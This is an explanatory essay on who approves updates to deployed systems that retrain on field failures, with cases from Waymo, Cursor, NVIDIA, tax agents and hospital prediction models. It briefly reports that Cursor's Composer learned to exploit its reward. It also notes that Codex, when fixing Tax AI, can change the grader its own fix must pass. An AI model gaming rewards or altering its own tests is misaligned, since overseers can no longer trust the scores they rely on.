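# Who should approve it when a deployed system learns from its own field failures

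## What it means for a deployed system to learn from its failures

Many AI systems keep changing after deployment. The maker collects the system's errors in use, trains a new version partly on them, and replaces the old version with it. Makers of driverless cars, fraud detectors and code-completion tools do this, and US rules now let makers of medical software do it under a plan agreed in advance. A person or an automated process has to decide whether each new version may be deployed.

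This section uses an invented example to introduce its vocabulary. A company runs a few hundred delivery robots on the pavements of a rainy city, and allows them out in rain only when it is light. The robots start tipping off kerbs because a film of water makes the edge of the kerb shine like the road below it, and the model that reads the camera images labels the drop as level ground. Engineers pull the recordings of forty falls, mark where each kerb really was, and retrain the model with these images added to its training data. The new version finds wet kerbs in nearly every test. The company installs it on ten robots, then on all of them. A month later, pleased with the results, it lets the fleet out in heavy rain.

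Each fall, and each wobble at the edge that a robot recovers from, is a *field failure*, meaning an error, near miss or unwanted behaviour during real use. The *retraining pipeline* is the series of steps that collect field data, turn them into training examples or rewards, and train, test and release a new version. The new version is a *release candidate* until someone approves it for use. An *approval gate* is a point in the pipeline that a change cannot pass until a named person, body or automatic test accepts it. *Change control* is the wider set of rules for proposing, testing, approving, recording and reversing changes to the product. The company used a *staged rollout* when it started with ten robots, because a small share of the fleet got the new version first and the rest would follow only if monitoring found no problem. If those ten had begun to freeze at every puddle, the company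 could have done a *rollback*, which means restoring the old version. "Light rain only" describes the robots' *operating envelope*, the conditions in which a system is allowed to work, which is usually called the operational design domain for automated vehicles.

The company could still get this wrong. Suppose the new version misses snow-covered kerbs that the old version found. This is a *regression*, a case or ability that the old version handled and the new one does not. The company's test might tolerate a small loss of this kind. The largest loss that a test still accepts as "no worse" is its *non-inferiority margin*. Small losses can add up over a series of updates, even if each version is acceptable compared with the one before. Statisticians call this decline *bio-creep*. The new version might also make robots avoid puddles entirely. The fleet would then record few wet kerbs, so the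 next version would have little data on them to learn from. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs change the data from which it or its successor later learns.

Real delivery robots resemble the invented ones. In March 2026, two robots from different companies hit bus shelters in Chicago within three days. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* that developers can hardly predict what will go wrong on an unstructured street. One of the two companies, Coco Robotics (2026), advertises a loop in which it collects data from deployed robots, including on flooded streets in Miami and in heavy snow in Chicago, and uses the data to improve its models. The same press release announces that its new robots will move from the pavement to bike lanes and roads where the law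 allows. It gives no failure rates from before or after the learning, so it is evidence that the company learns from deployment but hardly any evidence of how well this works.

### Three ways to learn after release

A *locked model* does not change its behaviour after release unless someone installs a new version, so a robot that falls off a certain kind of kerb will keep falling off that kind. Makers lock models to keep untested behaviour out of service, but a locked model can still perform worse over time because the conditions it works in change. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, names shifts in clinical practice and in the patient population as causes of this decline in medical software.

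Developers can respond to the decay by retraining periodically, which produces a sequence of locked models. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls a model updated this way "adaptive". Its maker trains it in distinct steps, usually because the inputs have changed, performance has dropped, a lot of new data has accumulated or better technology has become available. Each step produces a fixed version that someone can test, but a human doesn't have to start the step. In the fraud-detection system that *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes, software starts a new round of training whenever the seven-day average of the main performance measure falls 5% below its stable level after the last update. A company can automate the start of training without automating the decision to release the new version,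 or the reverse.

Under continuous learning, the model updates itself with each new example or task while it works, rather than in separate steps. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that this should be the norm for systems trained by reinforcement learning (training by a reward signal) wherever the reward remains available in use. With periodic retraining, they say, performance falls until it crosses a threshold set by human experts, jumps after retraining, and then falls again. One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 deployed a system that matches drivers to riders and learns from the outcomes in real time. Lyft credited the system with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Its developers conceded that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran long experiments that switched between the old and new systems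 before they released it everywhere.

Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, is another of their examples, but it fits the category less well. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and its maker takes an hour and a half to two hours to release a model, gather data on it and prepare the next update. Strictly, this is fast periodic retraining, since each model is a separate version. Approval depends on whether there is a fixed model to test and enough time to test it before users get it. Two hours is plenty of time to run an automatic test but gives a committee very little time to review an update.

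*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) explains how this affects testing. Ordinary retraining can overwrite every weight in the model (the numbers that training adjusts), so retraining the system to handle kerbs may change unrelated behaviour. The maker therefore has to test the whole system against a frozen record of the old behaviour and keep the old version for a rollback. Open-ended continuous learning undermines that routine because the behaviour changes too often for a periodic test to describe it.

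Behdin and colleagues answer the worry that learning in deployment is unsafe by arguing that a fixed model also carries risks, because it either degrades or needs human intervention. They recommend constant monitoring, with a fallback model ready to take over. This is a good argument against never updating a model, but a much weaker one against periodic retraining, which also repairs decay and leaves a tested version each time. They still object that periodic retraining loses performance between updates, and that human judgement limits when and how the model changes. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the harm an untested change could do, and a bad code suggestion does less harm than a robot in a bus lane. They also restrict their case to settings where the reward signal is trustworthy. A robot's tilt sensor may not meet that condition, because it will register every fall from a kerb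 but may register no near misses.

### Changing the weights, or changing something else

The company had options besides retraining. It could have written a rule that slows every robot to a crawl near a kerb when the pavement is wet. It could have marked the forty bad kerbs on the robots' map as places to avoid, or kept the fleet indoors whenever it rained. These fixes are quick to make and don't change the model's weights. A colleague can read a rule or a map edit and see what it will do, which nobody can do with a few million altered weights. But the fixes are also blunt. The map edit, for example, would not help a robot at a bad kerb that nobody had marked.

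Working systems mix these parts. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, describes the company's detailed maps as one more input alongside the sensors. It also describes an independent onboard layer that checks each path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. That layer itself uses AI, so what an outsider would take for a rule may be partly learned.

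Waymo's first response to a flood in the spring of 2026 was to restrict where its cars drove, rather than change the model driving them. On 20 April, one of its unoccupied cars detected potentially impassable water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recorded in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, that on the same day it used weather controls and map changes to keep its 3,791 vehicles away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. When it filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy and did not tell the regulator whether this would involve retraining. A claim that Waymo fixed the flooding problem could therefore mean that the cars now handle floods better, or only that they encounter fewer of them.

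### Five things that someone could approve

"Approving the update" sounds like one decision. The pipeline contains at least five:

1. Which field data enter training. The forty falls go in, but someone must also decide about the near misses, the robot that a child pushed over, and the footage of passers-by. Often the choice takes the form of a filter. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a model called the Critic automatically flags poor driving, and the flagged events become the raw material for new training examples.
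2. What the training rewards. A robot that earns reward only for staying upright may learn to wait at the kerb until the rain stops. One that earns it for deliveries per hour may learn to hurry. Coding assistants can measure how often users accept a suggestion, which is easier to count than whether the code was any good.
3. Which release candidate goes live. This is the decision that most people have in mind when they speak of approval.
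4. How far the operating envelope extends. The robots' good results came from light rain, and give little evidence about heavy rain, where water may hide the kerb completely.
5. The pipeline itself. An approver can examine the procedure once and then let every change that follows it go through. The FDA proposed something like this in 2019, and its current form is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a plan that a medical device regulator authorizes in advance and that lists future changes and the test for each. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that a maker with such a plan can skip a new application for each covered change.

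Waymo's practice shows that a company can approve a software release separately from the conditions in which its cars may drive. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms as separate occasions for judging readiness. After seven of its cars drove into active freeway construction zones on 18 May 2026, an internal committee restricted freeway driving. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo began installing corrected software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, so for nine days some cars had the corrected software but had not regained permission to drive on freeways.

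Approving one item can also hide a problem in another. The robot company's data filter might discard snowy footage as too blurred to label, and the engineers might draw their test images through the same filter. A board that looks only at the release candidate would then see excellent scores and miss the mistake, which was made two decisions earlier.

### Who could do the approving

The candidates for the job are these:

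- An automatic test, which accepts or rejects a change by measured performance.
- The engineering team, which knows the change best and also built it.
- An internal safety board, made up of people at the company whose task is to judge the risk.
- The operator, meaning the firm, hospital or other body that runs the system and may not have built it.
- A regulator, a public authority with legal power over the product.
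- The people exposed to the risk, such as pedestrians or patients, directly or through someone they elect.

An automatic test can be more elaborate than a pass mark. In the scheme that Feng studied, each proposed version is locked when it joins a pool. Software compares the versions on fresh monitoring data, decides how much weight each should get in the deployed system, and may also have the system abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty. A robot might abstain by stopping to call a human. In simulations, the software learned to abstain more when performance often dropped, and to approve good changes quickly when conditions were stable. Feng also proved an upper limit on the average risk under two main assumptions: conditions drift only within known bounds from one period to the next, and the correct answer eventually arrives for every monitored case. Many field failures would not meet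 the second assumption, since nobody may ever learn that a robot had a near miss at a kerb.

At the other end of the list, residents of Chicago have had some say over real delivery robots. Daniel La Spata, an alderman (a member of the city council), held a public meeting with two robot companies and then ran an online survey. Futurism's *You've Been Served* reports that he effectively banned the companies' expansion into his ward, and La Spata told GovTech that the residents who answered had overwhelmingly opposed it. People with a grievance may well be more likely to fill in such a survey. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reports that Bill Conway, whose ward was the testing ground for the robots, said he had received only a handful of questions. The residents had a say in the operating envelope, meaning where the robots may go, but nobody asked them about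 a release candidate, and it is hard to picture what they would have looked at to judge one.

### Delay and haste

These approvers all face the same conflict. If the robot company spends another month on tests, its robots will keep falling off wet kerbs in the meantime. If it releases the new version tomorrow, it may replace a fault it understands with one it has never seen. Writers on medical AI call a version of this the update problem. According to *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025), a regulator that approves systems that keep learning may expose patients to risks that develop later, while one that approves only locked systems gives up much of the benefit that learning could bring patients.

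A Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the company's cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and those cars drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo has not said that it trained this release on field failures, so the case is evidence about software updates in general.

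Engineers traced the fault in October, a committee approved a special release on 30 October, and after validation Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The cars received 12 citations for this behaviour, the last on 14 November, during the rollout. There were no collisions. A faster rollout might have prevented a few of the citations, but the repair would have had less testing, and an update had caused the fault in the first place. Waymo could perhaps have gone back to its early August software, but it would have lost any other improvements in the newer release. It did not tell the regulator whether anyone had considered that option.

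Restricting the conditions in which a system operates makes delay less dangerous, as it did on the flooded roads. However, it burdens the people who relied on the service. The robot company's customers can pick up their own dinner when it rains, while a hospital that switches off a failing diagnostic model needs another way to get its scans read.

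## How a field failure becomes a new release

When a delivery robot falls off a wet kerb, the failure goes through seven steps before it changes how the fleet drives. At each step, a person either makes a choice or has handed it to software.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | A choice to make or delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Everything the robots record | Suspected failures | Does a wobble count, or only a fall? |
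| Select | Suspected failures | Cases to learn from | Do blurred images of snow stay in? |
| Label or score | Selected cases | Examples with a right answer, or rewards | Who says where the kerb really was? |
| Train | New examples and older data | A release candidate | How much old data goes into the mix? |
| Test | The candidate, the current version and test cases | Measured performance of both | Which tests, and how large a loss is tolerable? |
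| Release | The candidate and its test results | A new version in service, or no change | Who decides, and how many robots get it first? |
| Monitor | Records from the new version | A reason to continue, roll back or retrain | What result triggers a rollback? |

The steps form a loop, because the next round of failures comes from the new version's records. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts through robots and other machines, writes one round in mathematical notation. Without the simulator, which the survey updates along with the model, it looks like this:

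$$
\begin{aligned}
B_k &= \text{Collect}(\pi_k)\\
D_{k+1} &= D_k \cup \text{Curate}(B_k)\\
\tilde{\pi} &= \text{Train}(D_{k+1})\\
\pi_{k+1} &= \text{Accept}(\tilde{\pi}, \pi_k; E)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the model in service during round $k$, $B_k$ is the batch of field data it produces, and $D_k$ is all the training data so far. The release candidate is $\tilde{\pi}$, and $E$ is a set of test cases from conditions never included in training. Accept takes both the old model and the candidate because it can return either, so a round may end with no release. Each round only adds training data, so a bad example that gets past Curate stays there for every later round unless someone removes it. Curate and Accept could each be a committee or a script without changing the equations.

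According to the survey, these loops have worked best where success is easy to detect. Sensors in a robot hand can detect whether it is holding something, so early robots that learned from their own large-scale practice mostly practised grasping. A chatbot has no equivalent sensor to detect whether its response succeeded.

### From 495 complaints to a new router

Shukla, Knowles and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA give numbers for most of the steps in *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025). More than 30,000 NVIDIA employees can ask an in-house assistant about holidays, benefits or the cafeteria menu. A routing model sends each question to one of seven specialised parts of the system.

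The team detected failures mainly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In three months it collected 729 thumbs up and 495 thumbs down. Employees asked about 2,000 questions a week, so they rated roughly one answer in twenty. The team also recorded indirect signs of failure, such as an employee asking the same question again.

A thumbs-down doesn't show which part of the system failed. One employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada gives and got no answer, because the router had sent the question to the part that holds public-holiday calendars. Another asked about the "RESS planning team", and a model that rephrases questions expanded RESS to "Resource" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". The team attributed about 5% of the complaints to routing and about 3% to rephrasing, and chose to work on those, leaving the other 91.5% out of this round of training.

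The team used a language model as a judge to find routing errors. It flagged 140 cases, of which 32 (23%) were real errors. Shukla and colleagues report a 77% detection rate, but that is the share of flags that were wrong. If the flags had gone into training unchecked, most of the "corrections" would have been mistakes.

Rephrasing errors needed more manual work. Reviewers read 250 complaints, found ten such errors and kept four. A larger language model then wrote 5,000 synthetic examples modeled on those four. The team trained a new rephrasing model on most of the examples and tested it on a tenth of them, where it scored 77.5% against the old model's 73.8%. Because all the test questions were based on the same four complaints, the gain is weak evidence that the new model does better on questions employees really ask.

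The new router matched the old one's 96% accuracy on the test with a model about a tenth of the size, and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. The update began with routing errors, but it made the router faster and cheaper without improving its accuracy on this test. For release, Shukla and colleagues recommend staged rollouts, a defined rollback procedure and clear handoffs between data scientist, engineer and product manager, but they don't say which of these people decides.

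An average score like 96% can also hide a failure that matters much more than the others. *RL-ADA* (2026), which describes a training method for customer-service agents in banking, therefore proposes a stricter gate. Before release, a candidate would have to pass at least 90% of tests on fraud detection, compromised accounts and identity checks, whatever its overall score. The method retrains on failed and successful conversations in a ratio of 70 to 30, with no human labelling. Its developers have not yet connected it to live customer outcomes, so the gate and the retraining loop are still only proposals for real use.

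### Waymo's outer learning loop

Waymo described its own pipeline in December 2025 and called it the "outer learning loop". In its inner loop, Waymo trains the driving model in a simulator using rewards and penalties, which requires no field failure. The outer loop starts when the Critic flags poor driving in the records of driverless trips. In an August 2026 update, Waymo added feedback from riders and communities as another source, and described automatic labelling software that sorts the extracted data.

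The Critic checks for danger, and it also evaluates how smoothly a car turns and how comfortable the braking feels. Someone at Waymo must have decided how much a jerky stop matters compared with a traffic violation, and the Critic now applies that decision to millions of miles of driving a week. Waymo says this frees its engineers to concentrate on the hardest cases, but it also means they may never look at an event the Critic does not flag.

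Next, Waymo generates a better alternative for the flagged event and uses it as training data, because a recording of bad driving shows only what the car should not have done. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, which a model can imitate, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds that older data. The company has not said whether people or software produce the alternatives, or who checks them. This matters because there is often more than one plausible correction, and the choice affects how the car drives. For example, a car that hesitated at a junction could learn to go sooner or to stop earlier.

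The retrained model then drives in the simulator, where the surrounding traffic reacts to it. The Critic, which Waymo built on the same foundation model as the driving software, verifies the fix. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, which are too slow to run in a vehicle, and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour and run in the cars. Testing the teacher would therefore not establish whether the student is safe.

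In the last step, Waymo releases the new version only after using its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk". According to the August update, Waymo combines its measurements with expert human judgement, and in the school-bus recall a company committee approved a release. So Waymo has delegated detection, sorting and at least part of the checking to software, but people still make the final decision. Waymo has not published how many candidate releases are rejected at this step, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict it is.

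### Cursor's release cycle

Cursor, the company behind the code-completion tool Tab, also makes Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company retrains Composer on users' reactions.

Each cycle begins with the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. The code editor records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from these interactions and converts them into rewards. Training then adjusts all the weights. Cursor runs automatic test suites on the new checkpoint to check for significant regressions and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

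Speed is part of Cursor's method because this kind of training works best on "on-policy" data, meaning data produced by the model being trained. If a committee spent a week on every checkpoint, Cursor could either make one adjustment a week or keep training on reactions to an outdated version. Jackson and colleagues warn that outdated data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. This is a more specific reason for Cursor to keep its gate quick than the general loss of performance that Behdin and colleagues object to.

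People still shape the gate, because they choose the tests. One of the suites is CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. Its tasks come from real coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and its instructions are shorter and vaguer. In one task, the model gets a terse complaint about a failed retry and has to trace the fault to a build tool, despite irrelevant warnings in the logs. CursorBench is demanding, and Cursor regularly renews it, but it samples the work of people who build an AI code editor, so a checkpoint that became worse at some quite different kind of programming might still pass. Jackson and colleagues also don't state the gate's non-inferiority margin, which is how large a regression it would tolerate before stopping a release.

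Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Jackson and colleagues give no group sizes, underlying rates or margins of error, so a reader cannot tell how much of the two smaller changes could be due to chance. The measures are also indirect, since an edit may stay in the code because it is correct or because nobody has found the bug yet.

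In Cursor's account, good test results lead straight to deployment, with no mention of a human approving each release, though an engineer may well watch every rollout. People do intervene at other points. When monitoring showed that Composer had learned to exploit its reward, the team changed the reward. Cursor (2026) has since announced that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August, so the release procedure may have changed.

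### A human choice inside the reward

The retraining of Tab shows how much a person can decide without looking at any release candidate. Bad suggestions distract programmers. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, work through a simplified case in which Tab should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying quiet. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

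$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will stay quiet below that point. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 50%, and the same users and the same training method would produce a much quieter tool.

The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That works out to about as many accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the gain was almost entirely in fewer interruptions. Whether that is the best trade-off is a product decision, and an approver who saw only the finished model's acceptance rate would not know that anyone had made it.

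### Why Cursor can release every five hours

Waymo has published no cycle time for its outer loop. The closest available figure is for the school-bus repair, which took eight weeks from the first known violation to the last car's update. Cursor could have released about 270 checkpoints in that time.

The difference in possible harm explains much of this. A programmer can read Composer's edit and reject it, but a cyclist cannot reject a robotaxi's turn. Composer can still do harm, because it also runs commands on the user's computer, and some do their damage before anyone has read them. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure supplier, said that a model needs to meet a much higher standard before it learns from real users. A failed attempt in the product gives somebody a bad experience, whereas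 one in simulation wastes some computing time.

Cursor can probably also reverse a release faster than Waymo. Dzhulgakov said that swapping new weights into a running server pauses it for perhaps 30 seconds. Restoring an old checkpoint should take about as long, although neither company has published a rollback time. Waymo took twelve days to install its school-bus repair across the fleet in stages. A rollback restores only the software. It doesn't remove faulty code that a customer has already put into a product, or undo an injury.

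The systems are harder to rank by how clear their failure signals are. *Learning on the Job* (2026) distinguishes a verdict, which records only whether the outcome was right, from feedback that supplies the right answer. Cursor gets mostly verdicts, which are plentiful and usually arrive within an hour. But Jackson and colleagues call the resulting training objective noisy and need large batches of data to make progress. A user may complain because the model failed or because the request was unclear. For Waymo, a collision is about as clear as a signal can be, but collisions are rare. Most of what the Critic flags is driving that could have been better, and the quality of that signal depends on how well the Critic judges driving.

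Cursor can therefore use release as part of its testing. It gives users a checkpoint, sees how they respond, and can replace the checkpoint the same day. Waymo has to find out how a new version performs before releasing it, which is why so much of its loop runs in a simulator. A five-hour cycle is defensible for Composer mainly because most of its errors do little harm and the next version comes soon. The published evidence does not show that Cursor's tests are good enough to justify the same speed for a product that could do more damage.

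Composer may be moving towards that kind of product. Jackson and colleagues expect future versions to work in the background for hours before a user looks at the result. Users will then judge finished work, which gives a clearer signal than a reaction to one edit, but a faulty version will also do much more before anyone reacts. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the company was trying to shorten the cycle for now but would have to lengthen it later.

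### Pipelines that rewrite code or instructions

Some pipelines learn from field failures without changing the model's weights. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI and the investment company Thrive Holdings built for a network of accounting firms. The system, Tax AI, drafts tax returns from clients' documents. Accountants correct the drafts and file them, so the filed return provides the right answer for each field on the form.

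A correction may reflect an accountant's personal preference or a value from last year's return rather than an error by Tax AI. The pipeline therefore compares each draft with the filed return field by field, groups similar differences, and passes on only those that still look like product failures after review. Suppose Tax AI keeps missing the number of days a client rented out a property. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, receives test cases for that field along with the source documents and the program's code. It looks for the cause, changes the code, runs the new tests and broader regression tests, and submits the change to engineers for review. Ambiguous cases go back to the product team, and engineers remain responsible for what ships.

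In six weeks, the share of returns with at least 75% of fields correct rose from a quarter to 86%. It is unclear how much the automated loop contributed, because there was no comparison group and engineers were improving the product throughout. Rental properties alone took about six weeks and "substantial engineering oversight".

Codex can read the records of the original failure but cannot change them. It can change the grader, the program that scores the tests, if the grader is counting harmless differences as failures. That will sometimes be the right repair, but it lets the agent that proposes a fix also change the test that the fix has to pass. An engineer who reviews the new code without checking the grader could approve a release that scores better even though the product has become worse.

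*Self-Evolving Agents in Practice* (2026) describes OpenAI's published guide to self-retraining agents, in which four graders score an agent's output. If the scores are too low, another agent rewrites the instructions and the first one tries again. New instructions go live when at least three of the four graders pass them or the average score reaches 0.85, and a human steps in only after three failed attempts. Unlike the engineers at Tax AI, who see the software's apparent fixes, the people in this design see the cases that the software could not fix. The guide's rule is also lenient. One grader checks whether a summary keeps essential terms, but in principle an agent could drop all of them and still pass on the other three scores. The article's own adaptation for Codex adds a code review, so a person sees the new instructions before they go live.

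Human review can also reveal failures. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes an agent that audits shipping documents using written rules. Five similar errors trigger an update, which usually changes one or two rules, and the new rules have to pass a regression test on past cases. Human auditors still check every document as part of their normal work, so their decisions give the pipeline its correct answers without extra work. The plan is to gradually let high-confidence cases skip that check. Each skipped check saves an auditor's time but leaves the pipeline without a correct answer for that case, so a confident mistake could repeat well past five times without triggering an update.

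## How feedback loops distort what the system learns

A deployed system can spoil its training data even when everybody keeps perfect records, because its actions change the events that people record. Whoever approves the next version will usually be looking at the same records.

### Successful treatment looks like a false alarm

Suppose 100 hospital patients will deteriorate unless treated. An alarm flags 80 of them, and treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of those. The records show 60 deteriorations, 40 flagged, plus 40 flagged patients who stayed well. The records don't distinguish those 40 from patients who were never in danger, so they count as false alarms. The alarm caught 80% of the patients at risk, but a reviewer would calculate 40 out of 60, or 67%. A model retrained on these records will learn that the warning signs lead to deterioration half as often as they really do, and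 it may then fail to flag the next patient who shows them.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this loop with about 130,000 critical care admissions from two US hospital systems in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022; published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023). In the retraining experiment, they split the records into ten equal periods, trained a model on one period to predict death after admission to intensive care, and simulated its use in the next. They changed a chosen share of the deaths it had correctly predicted to survivals, as if the warning had led to successful treatment. Then they retrained on the altered records and repeated the process. After each round they reset the alarm threshold so that the model still caught 90% of deaths, so any loss in performance would show up as extra false alarms.

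Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a life, the model lost much of its specificity (the share of survivors it rightly leaves unflagged). After one retraining, specificity was 27%, compared with 44% in a run where nobody acted on the warnings. Averaged over all rounds, it was 48% instead of 60%, and it fell to 41% when half of the correct warnings saved a life. Most of the loss came in the first two or three rounds. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023) reports a relative loss of 9% to 39% after one retraining for the published version of the study.

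It is surprising that so few saved patients could damage the model so much, but two features of the design may have enlarged the effect. First, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly rated safe, to represent neglect by staff who relied on that rating. Second, Vaid and colleagues left earlier altered outcomes in place when they evaluated each new version, so the figures may reflect both a worse model and less reliable test data. However, they report that retraining impairs the model even with little or no neglect.

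In another of their experiments, using one model harmed a second that nobody had deployed yet. The hospital first used an alarm for acute kidney injury, which often precedes death. Of 1,074 deaths in the data, 404 followed a kidney injury, and when half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. A mortality model trained on the resulting records had 14.5% lower specificity. A hospital could therefore approve each model separately and still miss the effect of one on another.

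Retraining does help when predictions don't affect the outcome. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction from emergency triage* replayed six years of emergency department data. Retraining every half-year raised the model's score for ranking patients from 0.875 to 0.893, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Retraining every quarter gave 0.892, so the extra updates didn't improve the score further.

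A newer simulation, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), separates errors in measuring a model from damage to the model itself. It kept the model unchanged and varied only how often its alerts led to treatment. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the measured share of deteriorations caught was about 40% too low, and measured precision (the share of alerts that were right) was about 65% too low. An approver who trusted these figures might replace a good model with a worse one.

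Ansari and colleagues propose a correction, which for precision is

$$\text{corrected precision} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{C}{P(A)}.$$

Here $P(D \mid A)$ is the share of alarms followed by deterioration, $P(A)$ is the share of all patients flagged, and $C$ is the change in the overall deterioration rate that the alarm caused. Suppose the hospital in the example has 1,000 patients, and the alarm also flags 20 who were never in danger. Deterioration then follows 40 of 100 alarms, so precision appears to be 40%. But the alarm prevented 40 deteriorations among 1,000 patients, so $C$ is −0.04 and the corrected precision is 0.4 + 0.04/0.1, or 80%. This matches the true share, since 80 of the 100 flagged patients were in danger.

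Finding $C$ is difficult because nobody can observe how the treated patients would have fared without treatment. The hospital has to estimate $C$, assuming it has measured everything that affects both who gets treatment and who gets worse. No test can confirm that assumption. The method also works only for yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

Scotland's health service faced this problem when preparing to update SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. Family doctors had been able to see the third version's scores for years and may have given extra care to patients with high scores. The data for the fourth version could therefore make real risk factors look harmless. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission in Scotland* suggests showing doctors the higher of the old and new scores. This protects patients whose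 risk the new version underestimates but makes the scores slightly less accurate overall. SPARRA's developers warned of this distortion but did not measure its extent.

Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a model that gives a group of transplant patients a 9% chance of surviving severe lung failure. The hospital reserves artificial lung treatment for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't receive it and die. After retraining, the model puts the group's chance at zero. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a model can stay accurate after deployment while harming patients, and that a drop in its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients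 may be a sign of benefit. An approval gate based only on accuracy could therefore accept a harmful model or reject a helpful one.

### Failures that nobody records

The delivery robots' tilt sensors register 90% of falls from kerbs. Suppose the robots also force pedestrians off the pavement, and the company hears about only 10% of these incidents, through complaints. If each kind of failure happens 100 times a month, the company records about 90 falls and 10 pedestrian incidents. After retraining on these records, the new version stays well away from the kerb and drives in the middle of the pavement, where it gets in pedestrians' way.

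| | Kerb falls | Pedestrians forced aside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: true failures | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Before: recorded | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| After: true failures | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| After: recorded | 9 | 15 | 24 |

Recorded failures drop by 76%, but true failures drop by only 20%. The update prevents 90 falls and adds 50 incidents with pedestrians, so it does more harm than good if such an incident is more than 1.8 times as bad as a fall. Complaints rise from 10 to 15, but five extra complaints are easy to dismiss beside 81 fewer recorded falls. A safety board that knew the detection rates could estimate from the 15 complaints that about 150 incidents had occurred. But to learn those rates, someone has to find the incidents without relying on complaints.

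Gaps in what a system learns from its failures are harder to notice when the same software finds the failures and verifies the repairs. If a checker misses 90% of pedestrian incidents in the field records, it may miss the same ones when it reviews the new version in a simulator. Adding a separate checker that caught half of all incidents, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, would cut the share missed by both to 45%. Running the first checker twice might leave it at 90%.

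Waymo's Critic does both jobs. Waymo builds its Driver, Simulator and Critic on one foundation model and presents this as a strength because all three benefit from what the model learns. But a weakness in the model could also affect all three. If the model represents some rare object badly, the car may mishandle the object, the simulator may portray it wrongly, and the Critic may fail to flag the error. This risk is inferred from the design, and Waymo has published no figures on how often the Driver and the Critic miss the same thing.

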